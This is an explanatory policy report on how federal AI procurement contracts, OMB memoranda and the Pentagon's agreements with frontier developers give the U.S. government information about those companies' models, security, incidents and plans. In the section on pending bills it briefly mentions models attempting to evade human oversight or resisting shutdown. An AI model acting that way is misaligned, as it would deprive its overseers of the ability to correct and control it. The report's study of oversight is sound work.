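# Federal procurement contracts as a source of government visibility into frontier AI developers

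## How can buying AI tell the government about the company that makes it?

Federal procurement is how U.S. government agencies buy goods and services from private companies. Agencies now buy the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on the handful of companies that train these models, called frontier developers, which include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to a Stanford University count cited in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

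A purchase contract can require more of the seller than delivery. The seller may have to hand over test results, give notice before it changes the model, report security breaches or let the buyer run its own tests. Each of these duties gives the government some visibility into the developer, meaning reliable knowledge of its models, tests, security, incidents and plans. The seller agrees to these duties in exchange for the sale, whereas a regulatory reporting duty is imposed by law and applies whether or not the company sells anything to the government.

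The question of what a contract can reveal arose because, as GAO notes, a January 2025 presidential order rescinded the 2023 order that the federal reporting duty for frontier developers was based on. No general federal statute has replaced it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as of December 4, 2026, all still proposals.

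The government can also learn about AI developers through other channels, most of them voluntary. Developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, test models by agreement. Six companies promised audits and outside evaluations in a White House accord of September 2026, and *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) stresses that these commitments are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Two months later, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) found no published criteria for that process and no legal basis for it, only government pressure. California law, however, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, as summarized in *California Moves To Regulate Frontier AI With A Focus On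 Catastrophic Risk* (Mondaq).

### Five kinds of information

A government might want to know five kinds of things about a frontier developer. An ordinary customer needs some of them to judge the product, but others matter only to an authority that oversees the company.

| Information | What a buyer needs | What only an overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities before release | Test results and known limits of the version on sale, in the buyer's own uses | Results on dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack, early enough to act before release |
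| Internal deployment (the developer's own use of a model inside the company) | Almost nothing | Which unreleased models the company runs, with what permissions and for what work |
| Security of model weights (the numbers that training produces; whoever copies them can run the model) | Assurance that the service and the buyer's data are safe | Whether a foreign state or a criminal group could steal the weights |
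| Incidents | Breaches and faults that touch the buyer's data or service | Any serious incident, including one during testing or at another customer |
| Training plans | Notice of updates and of the date when a version retires | The scale, timing and expected abilities of models not yet trained |

Pending bills give a fair idea of the right-hand column. Representative Nathaniel Moran's proposal would give developers seven days to report the theft of model weights, a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful ones, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. All of these events can happen without a customer; a model can resist shutdown in a laboratory months before anyone offers it for sale.

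The larger bills also seek information about what happens inside the company. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest of the three, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described the FRONTIER Act as calling for incident reports, plans for severe risks and review by outside verifiers. Its sponsor has since been working on disclosure and audit requirements covering AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

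How far a buyer acts as an overseer depends on what it buys. GAO examined 13 federal AI acquisitions and found that agencies mostly bought AI as a service, which the vendor keeps running and changing. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems thought that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithms did. Such a customer has a reason to look at the company as well as the product. A military or intelligence agency has a further reason, because it is also paying the company to keep the model's weights secure. An adversary with a stolen copy could study the model's weaknesses at length.

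### From a presidential order to a remedy

It takes several steps to turn a policy in Washington into a developer's duty to disclose something, and the Department of Energy offers a complete example. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". An order of this type directs agencies and puts no duty on companies.

On December 11, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. In it, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) required agency heads to write the order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into new solicitations and orders for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

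Agencies then need contract language, which usually goes in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal contracts, or in an agency's supplement to it. Changing either requires formal rulemaking, usually with a public comment period. A class deviation is quicker because the agency approves a departure from the rules for a whole class of contracts and can apply it before any rulemaking. When the administration began rewriting the FAR in 2025, guidance cited by the Department of Commerce (2025) called on agencies to issue their deviations within 30 days of receiving model text. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, chose a deviation for its own AI clause in autumn 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause will remain policy until GSA rescinds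 it or makes it a formal rule. GSA's memorandum listing its deviations (GSA, 2026) lets its buying offices use new text immediately, before the effective date.

The Department of Energy used a simpler method, a letter to its contracting officers, the officials authorized to sign contracts for the government. The letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), had a ready-made contract clause attached and took effect on May 8, 2026, nine and a half months after the presidential order.

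The letter also governs the work before a contract exists. The office that wants an AI system must first assess its likely impact. For a high-impact system, the department's chief AI officer, lawyers and cybersecurity staff must all approve before the department awards the contract. The solicitation, the document that invites offers, should set minimum performance levels and ask for model documentation, a plan for bias testing, a description of where the data came from and a procedure for announcing updates. The contracting officer inserts the clause, and the winning company accepts it by signing the contract.

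While performing the contract, the contractor must supply documentation of the system's capabilities, limits and known risks without being asked. It must also give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources or safety policies that are likely to affect the outputs the government uses. It must provide other information only on request, including the system prompts (standing instructions that steer a model's behavior) and information about the red-teaming done before deployment (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and the monitoring done afterwards. An order about political bias has therefore given the government a right to ask for safety test records.

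Of the five kinds of information, the clause covers capabilities reasonably well, incidents only when users complain of bad outputs, and training plans only when they change a model the agency already uses. It doesn't cover internal deployment or the theft of weights. The agency gets the most revealing material only "at the Government's request", so what it learns depends on having an official who knows what to ask for. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed reported too little access to technical experts. One team at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled even to write the factors it would use to compare offers.

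If the contractor materially fails to comply, the government may send a written notice and set a deadline for fixing the problem. The contractor must then submit and carry out a corrective plan at its own cost. If that fails, the Department of Energy may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or seek to terminate the contract.

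When a clause is added matters as much as its wording. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to obtain AI for disaster planning because a new one would have taken too long, and its officials told GAO that they could not require the vendor to test the system after award. Under Energy's letter, contracting officers should add the new clause to older contracts where practicable, at the latest when they next extend one. Changing a master contract is faster because the change can also cover orders that agencies have already placed under it. GSA specified this for its government-wide contracts in a deviation on a different clause. Energy's letter does not cover national security systems, though the department encourages officers to apply it there, and for now it does not cover the contracts under which outside organizations run the national laboratories.

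### A condition or an advantage

An agency can ask for information in two ways when it compares offers. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, calls them a floor and a discriminator in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). A floor is a pass/fail requirement, so a company that will not supply a required test report, for example, cannot win. With a discriminator, the company may decline and still compete, but a rival that supplies the report earns a better technical rating or looks less risky.

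Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often the stronger tool at first, because companies change their conduct before anyone announces a mandate. She expects the advantage to become a requirement later. She cites FedRAMP, the federal security approval program for cloud services, as a precedent. It began as OMB guidance, became in practice a requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and was eventually written into statute.

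Pass/fail conditions and scoring advantages have different weaknesses as ways to get information from developers. A pass/fail condition yields the same document from every seller, but an agency that badly wants a particular model will hesitate to set a condition its developer might refuse. A scoring advantage yields information only from developers who choose to provide it, and those without a close rival have little incentive to do so. Agencies also buy much of their AI through catalogs and existing contracts, without a fresh competition, so evaluation scores have less effect on those purchases.

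### What gives a term force

Agencies usually sanction a developer by withholding payment or terminating the contract. The developer then loses at most the value of that contract, while the agency may lose a tool that its staff use daily. Stronger sanctions can also affect future contracts. A poor performance record counts against a company in later competitions, and suspension or debarment shuts it out of new federal contracts. An agency can also designate a supplier a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets it keep the supplier's products out of its contracts and subcontracts. The government did this to Anthropic in 2026 after a contract dispute. A court had temporarily blocked the designation by June, but Tillipman observes that every other frontier developer had by then seen the consequences of defiance.

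Under the False Claims Act, a company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The act also lets private parties sue in the government's name and keep a share of the proceeds, which gives a developer's employees a reason to come forward if they know a test report is false.

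Under the Energy clause, the parties agree that the transparency duties are material and are conditions of payment. This wording helps the government, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a contract's label is relevant, not decisive. The Court also held that if the government pays in full while it actually knows of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that keeps paying after it learns a test report is missing therefore weakens any later case against the company.

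Soft contract wording also makes false statements harder to prove. The Energy clause speaks of "reasonably designed processes" and of tests "where feasible", and GSA's clause, as Will reports, asks for "reasonable efforts" toward factual answers. If a company says it ran a certain test on a certain date, government lawyers can check its records. They would have a much harder time proving that its efforts were unreasonable. The act also generally doesn't help with facts that nobody asked for, since a developer that keeps quiet about a matter outside its contract has usually made no false statement to the government.

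### When someone else signs the contract

Agencies often buy AI from a company other than its developer. In August 2025, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its main purchasing schedule, a catalog of approved vendors and prices. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported that, at that time, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were also reaching agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms while they waited for their own FedRAMP approval.

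When an agency buys directly from an AI developer, it can question the company that knows the answer and can withhold payment from that company. If it buys through a cloud provider or reseller, the seller may not have the answer. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that one firm may develop the model, another host it and a third build it into the application, and that the firm that signs the contract remains responsible for a model it does not control. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* similarly notes that, under the June draft, the signing firm might have to ensure the compliance of an AI company with which it has no contract.

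The standard way to reach subcontractors is flow-down, a requirement that the main contractor pass a clause on to them. Energy's clause flows down to subcontractors at every tier, but under its instructions the contractor has to replace "the Contracting Officer" with "Contractor Representatives" in subcontracts. A main contractor gives the agency a summary of its yearly compliance check on request. A subcontractor would instead give its summary to the company above it, and the agency would have to ask that company for it.

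GSA's flow-down requirement is narrower. Will reports that it now applies only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had argued for in its comments. This limit is sensible for protecting data, but it reduces what the government can learn about developers, because a developer whose model runs entirely on another company's servers may never handle the data and so may fall outside the requirement.

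Commercial pressure partly fills this gap. A main contractor that certifies compliance can face False Claims Act liability if a failure further down its supply chain makes the certification false. Tillipman expects such contractors to protect themselves by writing incident reporting, audit cooperation and similar duties into their agreements with model providers. A developer that has never signed a federal contract might then have to disclose information because of a federal policy, but it would disclose it to its customer, and the government would learn only what the customer had to pass on.

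### Commercial buying and other transactions

Most of what frontier developers offer counts as a commercial product or service, which roughly means something the general public can also buy. The FAR allows agencies to buy such things through streamlined procedures, and GAO describes 2025 orders and rule changes that push agencies to do so wherever they can. In return, the government acts more like any other customer, and contracting officers are supposed to use only clauses that law or executive order requires or that fit customary commercial practice. A demand that no private customer would make therefore needs special backing. GSA's clause is an example of a demand with such backing, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that it covers commercial products in which a language model is a material feature. But agencies can also acquire AI without attaching any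 terms to it. GSA once bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot with it, which GSA officials told GAO the vendor had offered even though the agency hadn't required it.

Congress has allowed certain agencies to make other transaction agreements, which the Defense Department may use for research, prototypes and follow-on production. The FAR generally does not apply to these agreements, so they contain its standard clauses only if the negotiators include them. This freedom could improve visibility, since the department may ask for access that no standard clause provides. It also attracts companies that would refuse ordinary federal terms, but GAO has found that these agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than FAR contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department used them for four leading AI companies, with a ceiling of $200 million per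 agreement.

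## What do the Pentagon's agreements with frontier developers let it see?

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promotes the use of data and AI across the armed forces. On July 14, 2025, it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision, for combat, intelligence and office work. The office presented the awards as a way to speed up the military's use of AI and did not mention overseeing the companies.

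### Two million dollars under a ceiling of 200 million

A ceiling is the most the government may pay under an agreement, while an obligation is money it has legally committed. *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), from the Department of War (the Defense Department's name since that autumn), contains the official notices for three of the awards. Each notice gives a value of $200 million and an obligation of $1,999,998. One names AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco and doesn't mention xAI. It is almost certainly the xAI award, since CDAO announced only four awards and the other three companies have notices in their own names.

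Later records show little additional money. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's copy of the federal data on OpenAI's award, gives a start date of June 16, 2025, a month before the joint announcement. By March 31, 2026, the department had extended that agreement from one year to two and raised the obligation by one dollar. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and Google (*HQ08832590013*) both date from August 2025 and list about $2 million each, with end dates in July 2027. The visible total for all four companies is therefore about $8 million, or one percent of the combined ceiling. The true figure may be higher, because some of these entries are old and the records may not include payments for classified work.

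HigherGov also lists a one-year agreement from October 2025 under which U.S. Cyber Command obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI for AI platform training. That is more than CDAO had visibly committed to the company, even though CDAO's agreement has a far higher ceiling. Federal agencies commonly obligate much less than the ceilings on their AI contracts. For 2026, Brookings counted $7.2 billion in obligations against $91.8 billion in potential awards.

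The ceiling gives the Pentagon leverage mainly through the prospect of larger orders. A developer that refuses a request for information risks little committed money, but it may lose those orders. The department could release the uncommitted money in stages and ask for more disclosure at each one, though no published term shows it doing so.

### What the developers agreed to share

At first, most of what the public knew came from the companies. In June 2025, OpenAI described a pilot project for cyber defense and administrative work, such as helping service members get health care. The Department of War's notice of the same award also included "warfighting". Fortune (2025) reported xAI's plan to build custom models for national security customers, and Kelly (2025) announced Google's award in a company post. Anthropic came closest to describing a disclosure term, saying that the two sides would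 exchange "technical insights, performance data, and operational feedback" and that it would help defense experts anticipate hostile uses of AI. DefenseScoop reported that CDAO was not being fully transparent.

More details became public in September 2026, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced over 400 pages of agreements and amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an information-sharing provision in all four agreements. The companies must give the Pentagon access to their best language models, comment on its AI strategy and offer briefings on model performance, applications and expected trends. In return, they may receive military test datasets, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries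 use AI.

The Pentagon learns about the product from briefings on performance. Projections of "future trends in frontier AI maturation" could also reveal what a developer expects from models it hasn't yet trained. But the provision joins these topics with "or", so a company could perhaps satisfy it with a case study, without sharing its projections.

The companies also agreed to hold exercises to forecast risks and imagine threats. The stated reason is that developers can clearly see the next wave of technology and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" from near-term models. Of the known terms, this one comes closest to giving the government the training plans an overseer would want, because a developer can hardly discuss the dangers of its next model usefully without revealing some of what it expects the model to do.

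Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts the value of such forecasts. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far rest on little evidence and emphasize risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race. She also sees a conflict of interest in trusting companies to report the risks of their own products. Her objection is strongest when a forecast comes without test data to check it against. The department could still keep the forecasts and compare them with what later models do, which over a few years would give it some idea of whose forecasts to trust.

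Later amendments added further deliverables. The government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### What the prototype form removes

All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements, so several standard clauses don't apply unless the parties add them. An ordinary negotiated contract may give government auditors access to a company's cost records and require certified pricing data. Larger defense contracts can also require the company to follow the Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how it records the costs it charges to the government. Other defense clauses set who may use technical data and software, or impose cybersecurity duties.

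The department loses little visibility by giving up the standard accounting clauses. Those clauses show what a product cost to make, and commercial purchases are exempt from many of them anyway. None of them would have required a developer to disclose its tests for dangerous abilities or its internal use of a model. In exchange, the department obtained the risk-forecasting exercises, which no standard clause requires, and it could also seek raw test results or notice of a large training run.

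The law on these agreements also favors companies whose accounts the Pentagon has seldom examined. Under 10 U.S.C. 4022, the defense statute on prototypes, an agreement usually qualifies because a "nontraditional defense contractor" plays a significant part in it. A company counts as nontraditional if, for at least the previous year, it has performed no defense contract subject to full coverage by the Cost Accounting Standards. HigherGov's entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all record nontraditional participation, despite Google's size.

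The statute requires any agreement that provides for total payments above $5 million to include a clause letting GAO examine the records of the company and of others who take part in the work, until three years after the final payment. The clause does not apply to a company that made no other agreement in the previous year that gave a government body audit access. A senior contracting official can also waive the clause in the public interest after notifying Congress.

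It isn't public whether the four agreements contain this clause. They should if the threshold applies to the $200 million ceiling, but the sums obligated so far are well below the threshold, and HigherGov lists each agreement's potential value as only about $2 million. The statute is more naturally read as counting everything an agreement provides for, so GAO probably has a right of access. But an audit would most likely focus on the funded project rather than the developer's wider research.

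The statute lets the department give a prototype's participants a follow-on production award, which can be much larger, without a new competition if it chose them competitively and they completed the prototype successfully. The award can be an ordinary contract, to which the FAR's clauses would apply, or a second other transaction agreement. HigherGov records the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google awards as competed, so they appear to meet the first condition.

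The production award is probably the department's best chance to ask for more information, because the company then has the most to gain. Once staff rely on the system and no rival has made an offer, the department's threat to end the deal is less believable. With OpenAI, however, the department had already extended the work to classified networks in February 2026 by amending the prototype agreement.

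### Faster fielding and classified networks

The department announced its AI Acceleration Strategy on January 12, 2026, according to a letter to the defense secretary from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The strategy covers warfighting, intelligence and everyday administration, and the department wants to field new models within 30 days of their release. Under the strategy memo, officials are to procure models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in a post on longform.social, which is a weak source. The agreements of the following months are consistent with that instruction.

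Fast fielding probably has mixed effects on what the department learns. To deliver each new model within a month of its release, a company has to tell the department roughly what is coming so that technicians can prepare. But the deadline leaves the department less time for its own tests, so it relies more on the developer's. The deadline also gives the department no right to see a model before release, whereas the executive order of June 2026 at least invites developers to offer early access.

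On May 1, 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is not included because it refused to sign without limits on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The announcement discloses one substantive term, which allows the department to put the models to "lawful operational use". That term covers how the department may use the models and gives it no information about the companies.

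The department should still learn a good deal about a model from using it on department networks. It can record prompts and answers, see where the model fails and give several models the same task. Warren asked in July 2026 what testing of this kind the department does. Secrecy may limit the benefit, because an official who finds a dangerous weakness on a classified network may not be free to tell the civilian testers at CAISI.

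What the department can learn about a company depends on which company signed the agreement. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle host other developers' models, so they may not know how those models were trained. Warren points out that Reflection had not publicly released any model when it got its agreement. The department therefore couldn't draw on other customers' experience and presumably relied on what the company showed it.

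The Pentagon says it wants a range of suppliers to avoid being locked in to one. Having more suppliers should also make it harder for any one of them to refuse a request for information. So far, though, the Pentagon has visibly used this leverage to seek fewer restrictions on use rather than to get information. Warren cites reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use".

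### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on February 28 and extended on March 2, quotes part of the company's classified-network agreement. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but may not intentionally use it for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons or let it independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. Any use in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must first go through rigorous testing under an existing department directive.

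Nearly all of the published clauses in OpenAI's agreement restrict the Pentagon, not the company. The testing requirement would produce information about the product, but it is based on a directive the department already had to follow. OpenAI does not commit in these clauses to reporting anything about its other models, its security or its incidents.

The technical arrangements mostly give OpenAI visibility into the Pentagon. The company provides the model only through the cloud and keeps full discretion over the "safety stack" it runs, meaning the filters and checks around the model. It says this setup lets it verify independently that the department stays within the limits. The published clauses give the Pentagon no matching right to inspect the filters or to be told when OpenAI changes them. The department plans a working group with frontier developers and cloud providers to discuss emerging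 capabilities, among other things. It could learn about new capabilities early there if the companies volunteer the information.

Outsiders can't check these excerpts against the whole agreement. In March, The Intercept (2026) reported that an OpenAI representative had told a critic she was not obliged to share contract language. The company's public statements also differ on whether work for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. Its post says it would, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a "follow-on modification", which may be easier to arrange.

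The February 27 version that the government released under the lawsuit has a section headed "System Oversight". That section might be the most relevant to visibility, but the government withheld all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents. Its absence is weak evidence about those two companies, because the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements.

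The same version has a heading for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", again with the text removed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes fuller wording from a document from earlier in the negotiations, which defined the models as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

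If the testing deliverable stayed in the agreement, the Pentagon would learn how a special version of the product behaves when the department uses it. It could not learn this from a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. The confusion over the draft also suggests that the department's lawyers can have trouble determining what a company has agreed to.

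Warren complained in July 2026 that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard, and she asked for the full text of all eight agreements. Without the text, lawmakers can't tell what the Pentagon has a right to learn from these companies, or whether it has used that right.

Most of the known terms that yield any information concern the product. The right-hand column gives a judgment based on the published wording.

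| Term | Where it appears | What the Pentagon can learn about |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the best models | All four 2025 agreements | Product |
| Briefings on performance and applications | All four 2025 agreements | Product |
| Projections of trends and risk forecasting | All four 2025 agreements | Company, as far as it chooses to share its expectations |
| Training seminars and tabletop exercises (simulated scenarios) | All four 2025 agreements | Mostly neither |
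| Briefings on adversaries' AI | Google's 2025 agreement | Neither |
| Testing and refinement of mission models | OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, text redacted | Product |
| Company engineers working inside the military | OpenAI's February 2026 amendment | Product, and possibly the company |
| Lawful use, with limits on surveillance and weapons | OpenAI's published clauses | Neither |
| Safety filters under OpenAI's control | OpenAI's published description | Neither; OpenAI learns about the Pentagon's use |
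| "System Oversight" | OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, text redacted | Unknown |

### Working beside the developer's engineers

Under the February amendment, OpenAI places engineers inside the military to help government staff install and use its system. They may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. OpenAI says that safety and alignment researchers with security clearances will also stay involved. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the documents appeared to be the first to spell out the extent of this collaboration.

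Neither side has published an account of what the Pentagon learns from such contact, so it can only be inferred. A document covers the tests that a developer chose to run and describe. But an engineer fixing a failure on a military network may reveal in passing which faults the company already knew about, how long it takes to correct one and who at headquarters has to approve the change. Officials can also ask the engineer follow-up questions the same afternoon. Such access could partly make up for the shortage of technical experts that GAO found at agencies, although the engineer works for the seller. An engineer who has used unreleased models at the company might also mention something about them, within the limits of a confidentiality agreement.

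Officials can learn only a limited amount from the engineers, who are there to make the product useful. The people who plan training runs or guard the model weights presumably stay at the company. Whatever an official picks up in conversation leaves no record and would be hard to use as proof that the company broke a term of its agreement, and much of it is lost when the official changes jobs. Staff who need an engineer's help every day may also hesitate to press the company for awkward disclosures.

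A developer can also know little about how the military uses its models, even when the two cooperate closely. By July 2025, Anthropic's models were running on classified networks through Palantir, a defense software company. Yet according to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Officials who work alongside a developer's engineers could know just as little about the company's work in its own laboratories.

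## What must a developer disclose under the OMB rules?

The Pentagon negotiated its agreements with frontier developers privately, and most of the text is still secret. For ordinary government work, agencies buy AI under two public OMB memoranda. Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, April 2025) covers AI purchases in general, and M-26-04 (December 2025), on "unbiased AI principles", covers large language models.

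Both memoranda bind agencies, so a developer has no obligations under them until an agency writes a requirement into a solicitation or contract. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* argued that OMB's AI directives would bind contractors only once the government changed the FAR and its supplements. The Department of Energy later bound contractors without such a change, but every agency that wants to do the same has to write its own clause.

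### The general rules of April 2025

M-25-22 applies to nearly all federal agencies, including independent regulators. It took effect on September 30, 2025, for contracts that follow a new solicitation, and it applies to an older contract when the agency next uses an option to extend it. The Pentagon's four July 2025 agreements and GSA's August 2025 catalog listings came before that date.

OMB encourages agencies, "where appropriate", to give priority to documents that explain how a system works and let them track its performance. The terms are stricter for high-impact AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on matters such as a person's rights, access to government services or safety. For these systems, agencies must tell vendors which documents they will have to provide, and should require enough information to complete an impact assessment. Because the terms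 depend on how the agency plans to use the system, a vendor faces more questions about a modest program that screens benefit claims than about a frontier model that drafts emails.

During market research, agencies should, where practicable, seek detailed demonstrations under realistic conditions, including those of their own networks. When they compare offers, they must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". According to GAO, agencies commonly lack skilled testers. An agency without them can argue that very little testing was practicable.

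The strongest terms apply after award. Contracts must let the agency check the system's performance, risks and effectiveness regularly, for example every quarter. For its own evaluations, the agency must use test data that it has defined and that the vendor should not have access to, since the vendor could otherwise tune the model to the test. The vendor must provide the access and time that the agency needs. The agency may instead let the vendor do the testing, but it must then require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract must not stop officials from sharing the vendor's methods and results internally.

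All this testing checks whether a system suits the agency's purpose. It could reveal that a model writes poor legal summaries, but would not normally reveal that the model can break into computer networks.

OMB is less demanding about changes to the model. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and it tells them to consider asking for notice of new AI features. A vendor could therefore replace a tested model without notifying the agency and still comply with every term OMB requires.

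Agencies must also set terms for the use of government data. Their procedures should ensure that contracts permanently bar vendors from training public or commercial AI on non-public agency inputs, or on the resulting outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. An agency would need some information about a developer's training data to check compliance, but M-25-22 does not require contracts to provide it.

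Some contractors use AI in work for which the agency did not set out to buy AI, as when a consulting firm drafts a report with a chatbot. OMB's rules do not govern this incidental use, but agencies must decide whether each solicitation should require contractors to disclose it. These disclosures could show which developers' models are used for government work even when the developers have no federal contract, but they would reveal almost nothing about the developers themselves.

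M-25-22 replaced Young's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18. With the change, OMB dropped a 72-hour target for disclosing serious incidents with AI that affects rights or safety. It also dropped requirements for red-team results and for documentation of how developers trained general-purpose generative AI, including the computing power they used. OMB had also encouraged agencies to seek test results on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, which matter more to an overseer than to most buyers. Few contracts can contain the generative AI terms, because these applied only from March 23, 2025, eleven days before OMB withdrew them.

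### Purchases outside the rules

M-25-22 does not apply to intelligence agencies, or to AI that any agency buys as part of a national security system, a category that includes systems for intelligence and military operations. These buyers have the strongest reasons to ask whether a foreign state could steal a developer's weights. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks almost certainly fall under this exclusion. Excluded buyers can still negotiate their own disclosure terms, but M-25-22 does not require them to.

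M-25-22 also does not cover purchases of AI for basic, applied or experimental research, unless the agency is using the research to develop a particular AI application of its own. For example, a government laboratory that bought access to a model to study the model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry would not have to put M-25-22's terms on testing and monitoring into the contract. M-26-04 has no research exclusion, so the laboratory would still have to request that memorandum's basic documents if the model were a language model.

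The exclusion for common commercial products matters more for everyday office work. The Department of the Interior (2026) repeats it in its own policy. Under M-25-22, an agency must consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A standard word processor that corrects spelling meets both conditions and is exempt. A chatbot subscription has no substantial use apart from AI, so the rules apply to it.

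The rules would cover an office suite with a built-in AI assistant if the agency used the suite mainly for its AI features. But an agency that buys the suite for documents and spreadsheets could give thousands of employees access to a frontier model without collecting any information about the model. M-26-04 partly closes this gap by requiring agencies to request information about language models even when they come inside other software.

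### The December 2025 memorandum

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into the model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

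Officials can test whether answers are true, but they can seldom tell from answers alone what a developer intended. The order therefore lets vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. This made the policy on political bias largely a disclosure requirement. *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring on Mondaq, called OMB's guidance "relatively limited" because it bans no particular model and only requires the vendor to provide information.

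M-26-04 applies to executive and military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations. It has no separate exemption for intelligence agencies, but it excludes national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It took effect immediately for new solicitations and orders. Where practicable, agencies should add the terms to existing contracts before extending them. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. Agencies do not have to apply the rules to models they get under a free, open-source license, but they should examine such models before using them.

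Agencies must request four things from the vendor in every solicitation for a language model: an acceptable use policy that sets out proper and improper uses; a model, system or data card; resources for users, such as tutorials; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An ordinary inbox is enough to meet the reporting requirement.

An agency may request more if its planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests that models serving the public may need the extra scrutiny. The optional items include:

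- what the developer did in training to make answers factual
- the system prompts
- the types of output that safety filters block
- red-teaming for bias
- the methods and results of bias evaluations, such as tests with paired prompts on political topics
- changes to the model's output by a vendor that did not develop it

An agency may also ask whether any training or development took place outside the United States and, if so, what was done and in which country. It may ask what the developer changed to comply with the regulations of any government other than the U.S. federal government. That wording covers foreign governments and, read literally, American states, so an agency could learn how a developer had altered a model to comply with California's regulations.

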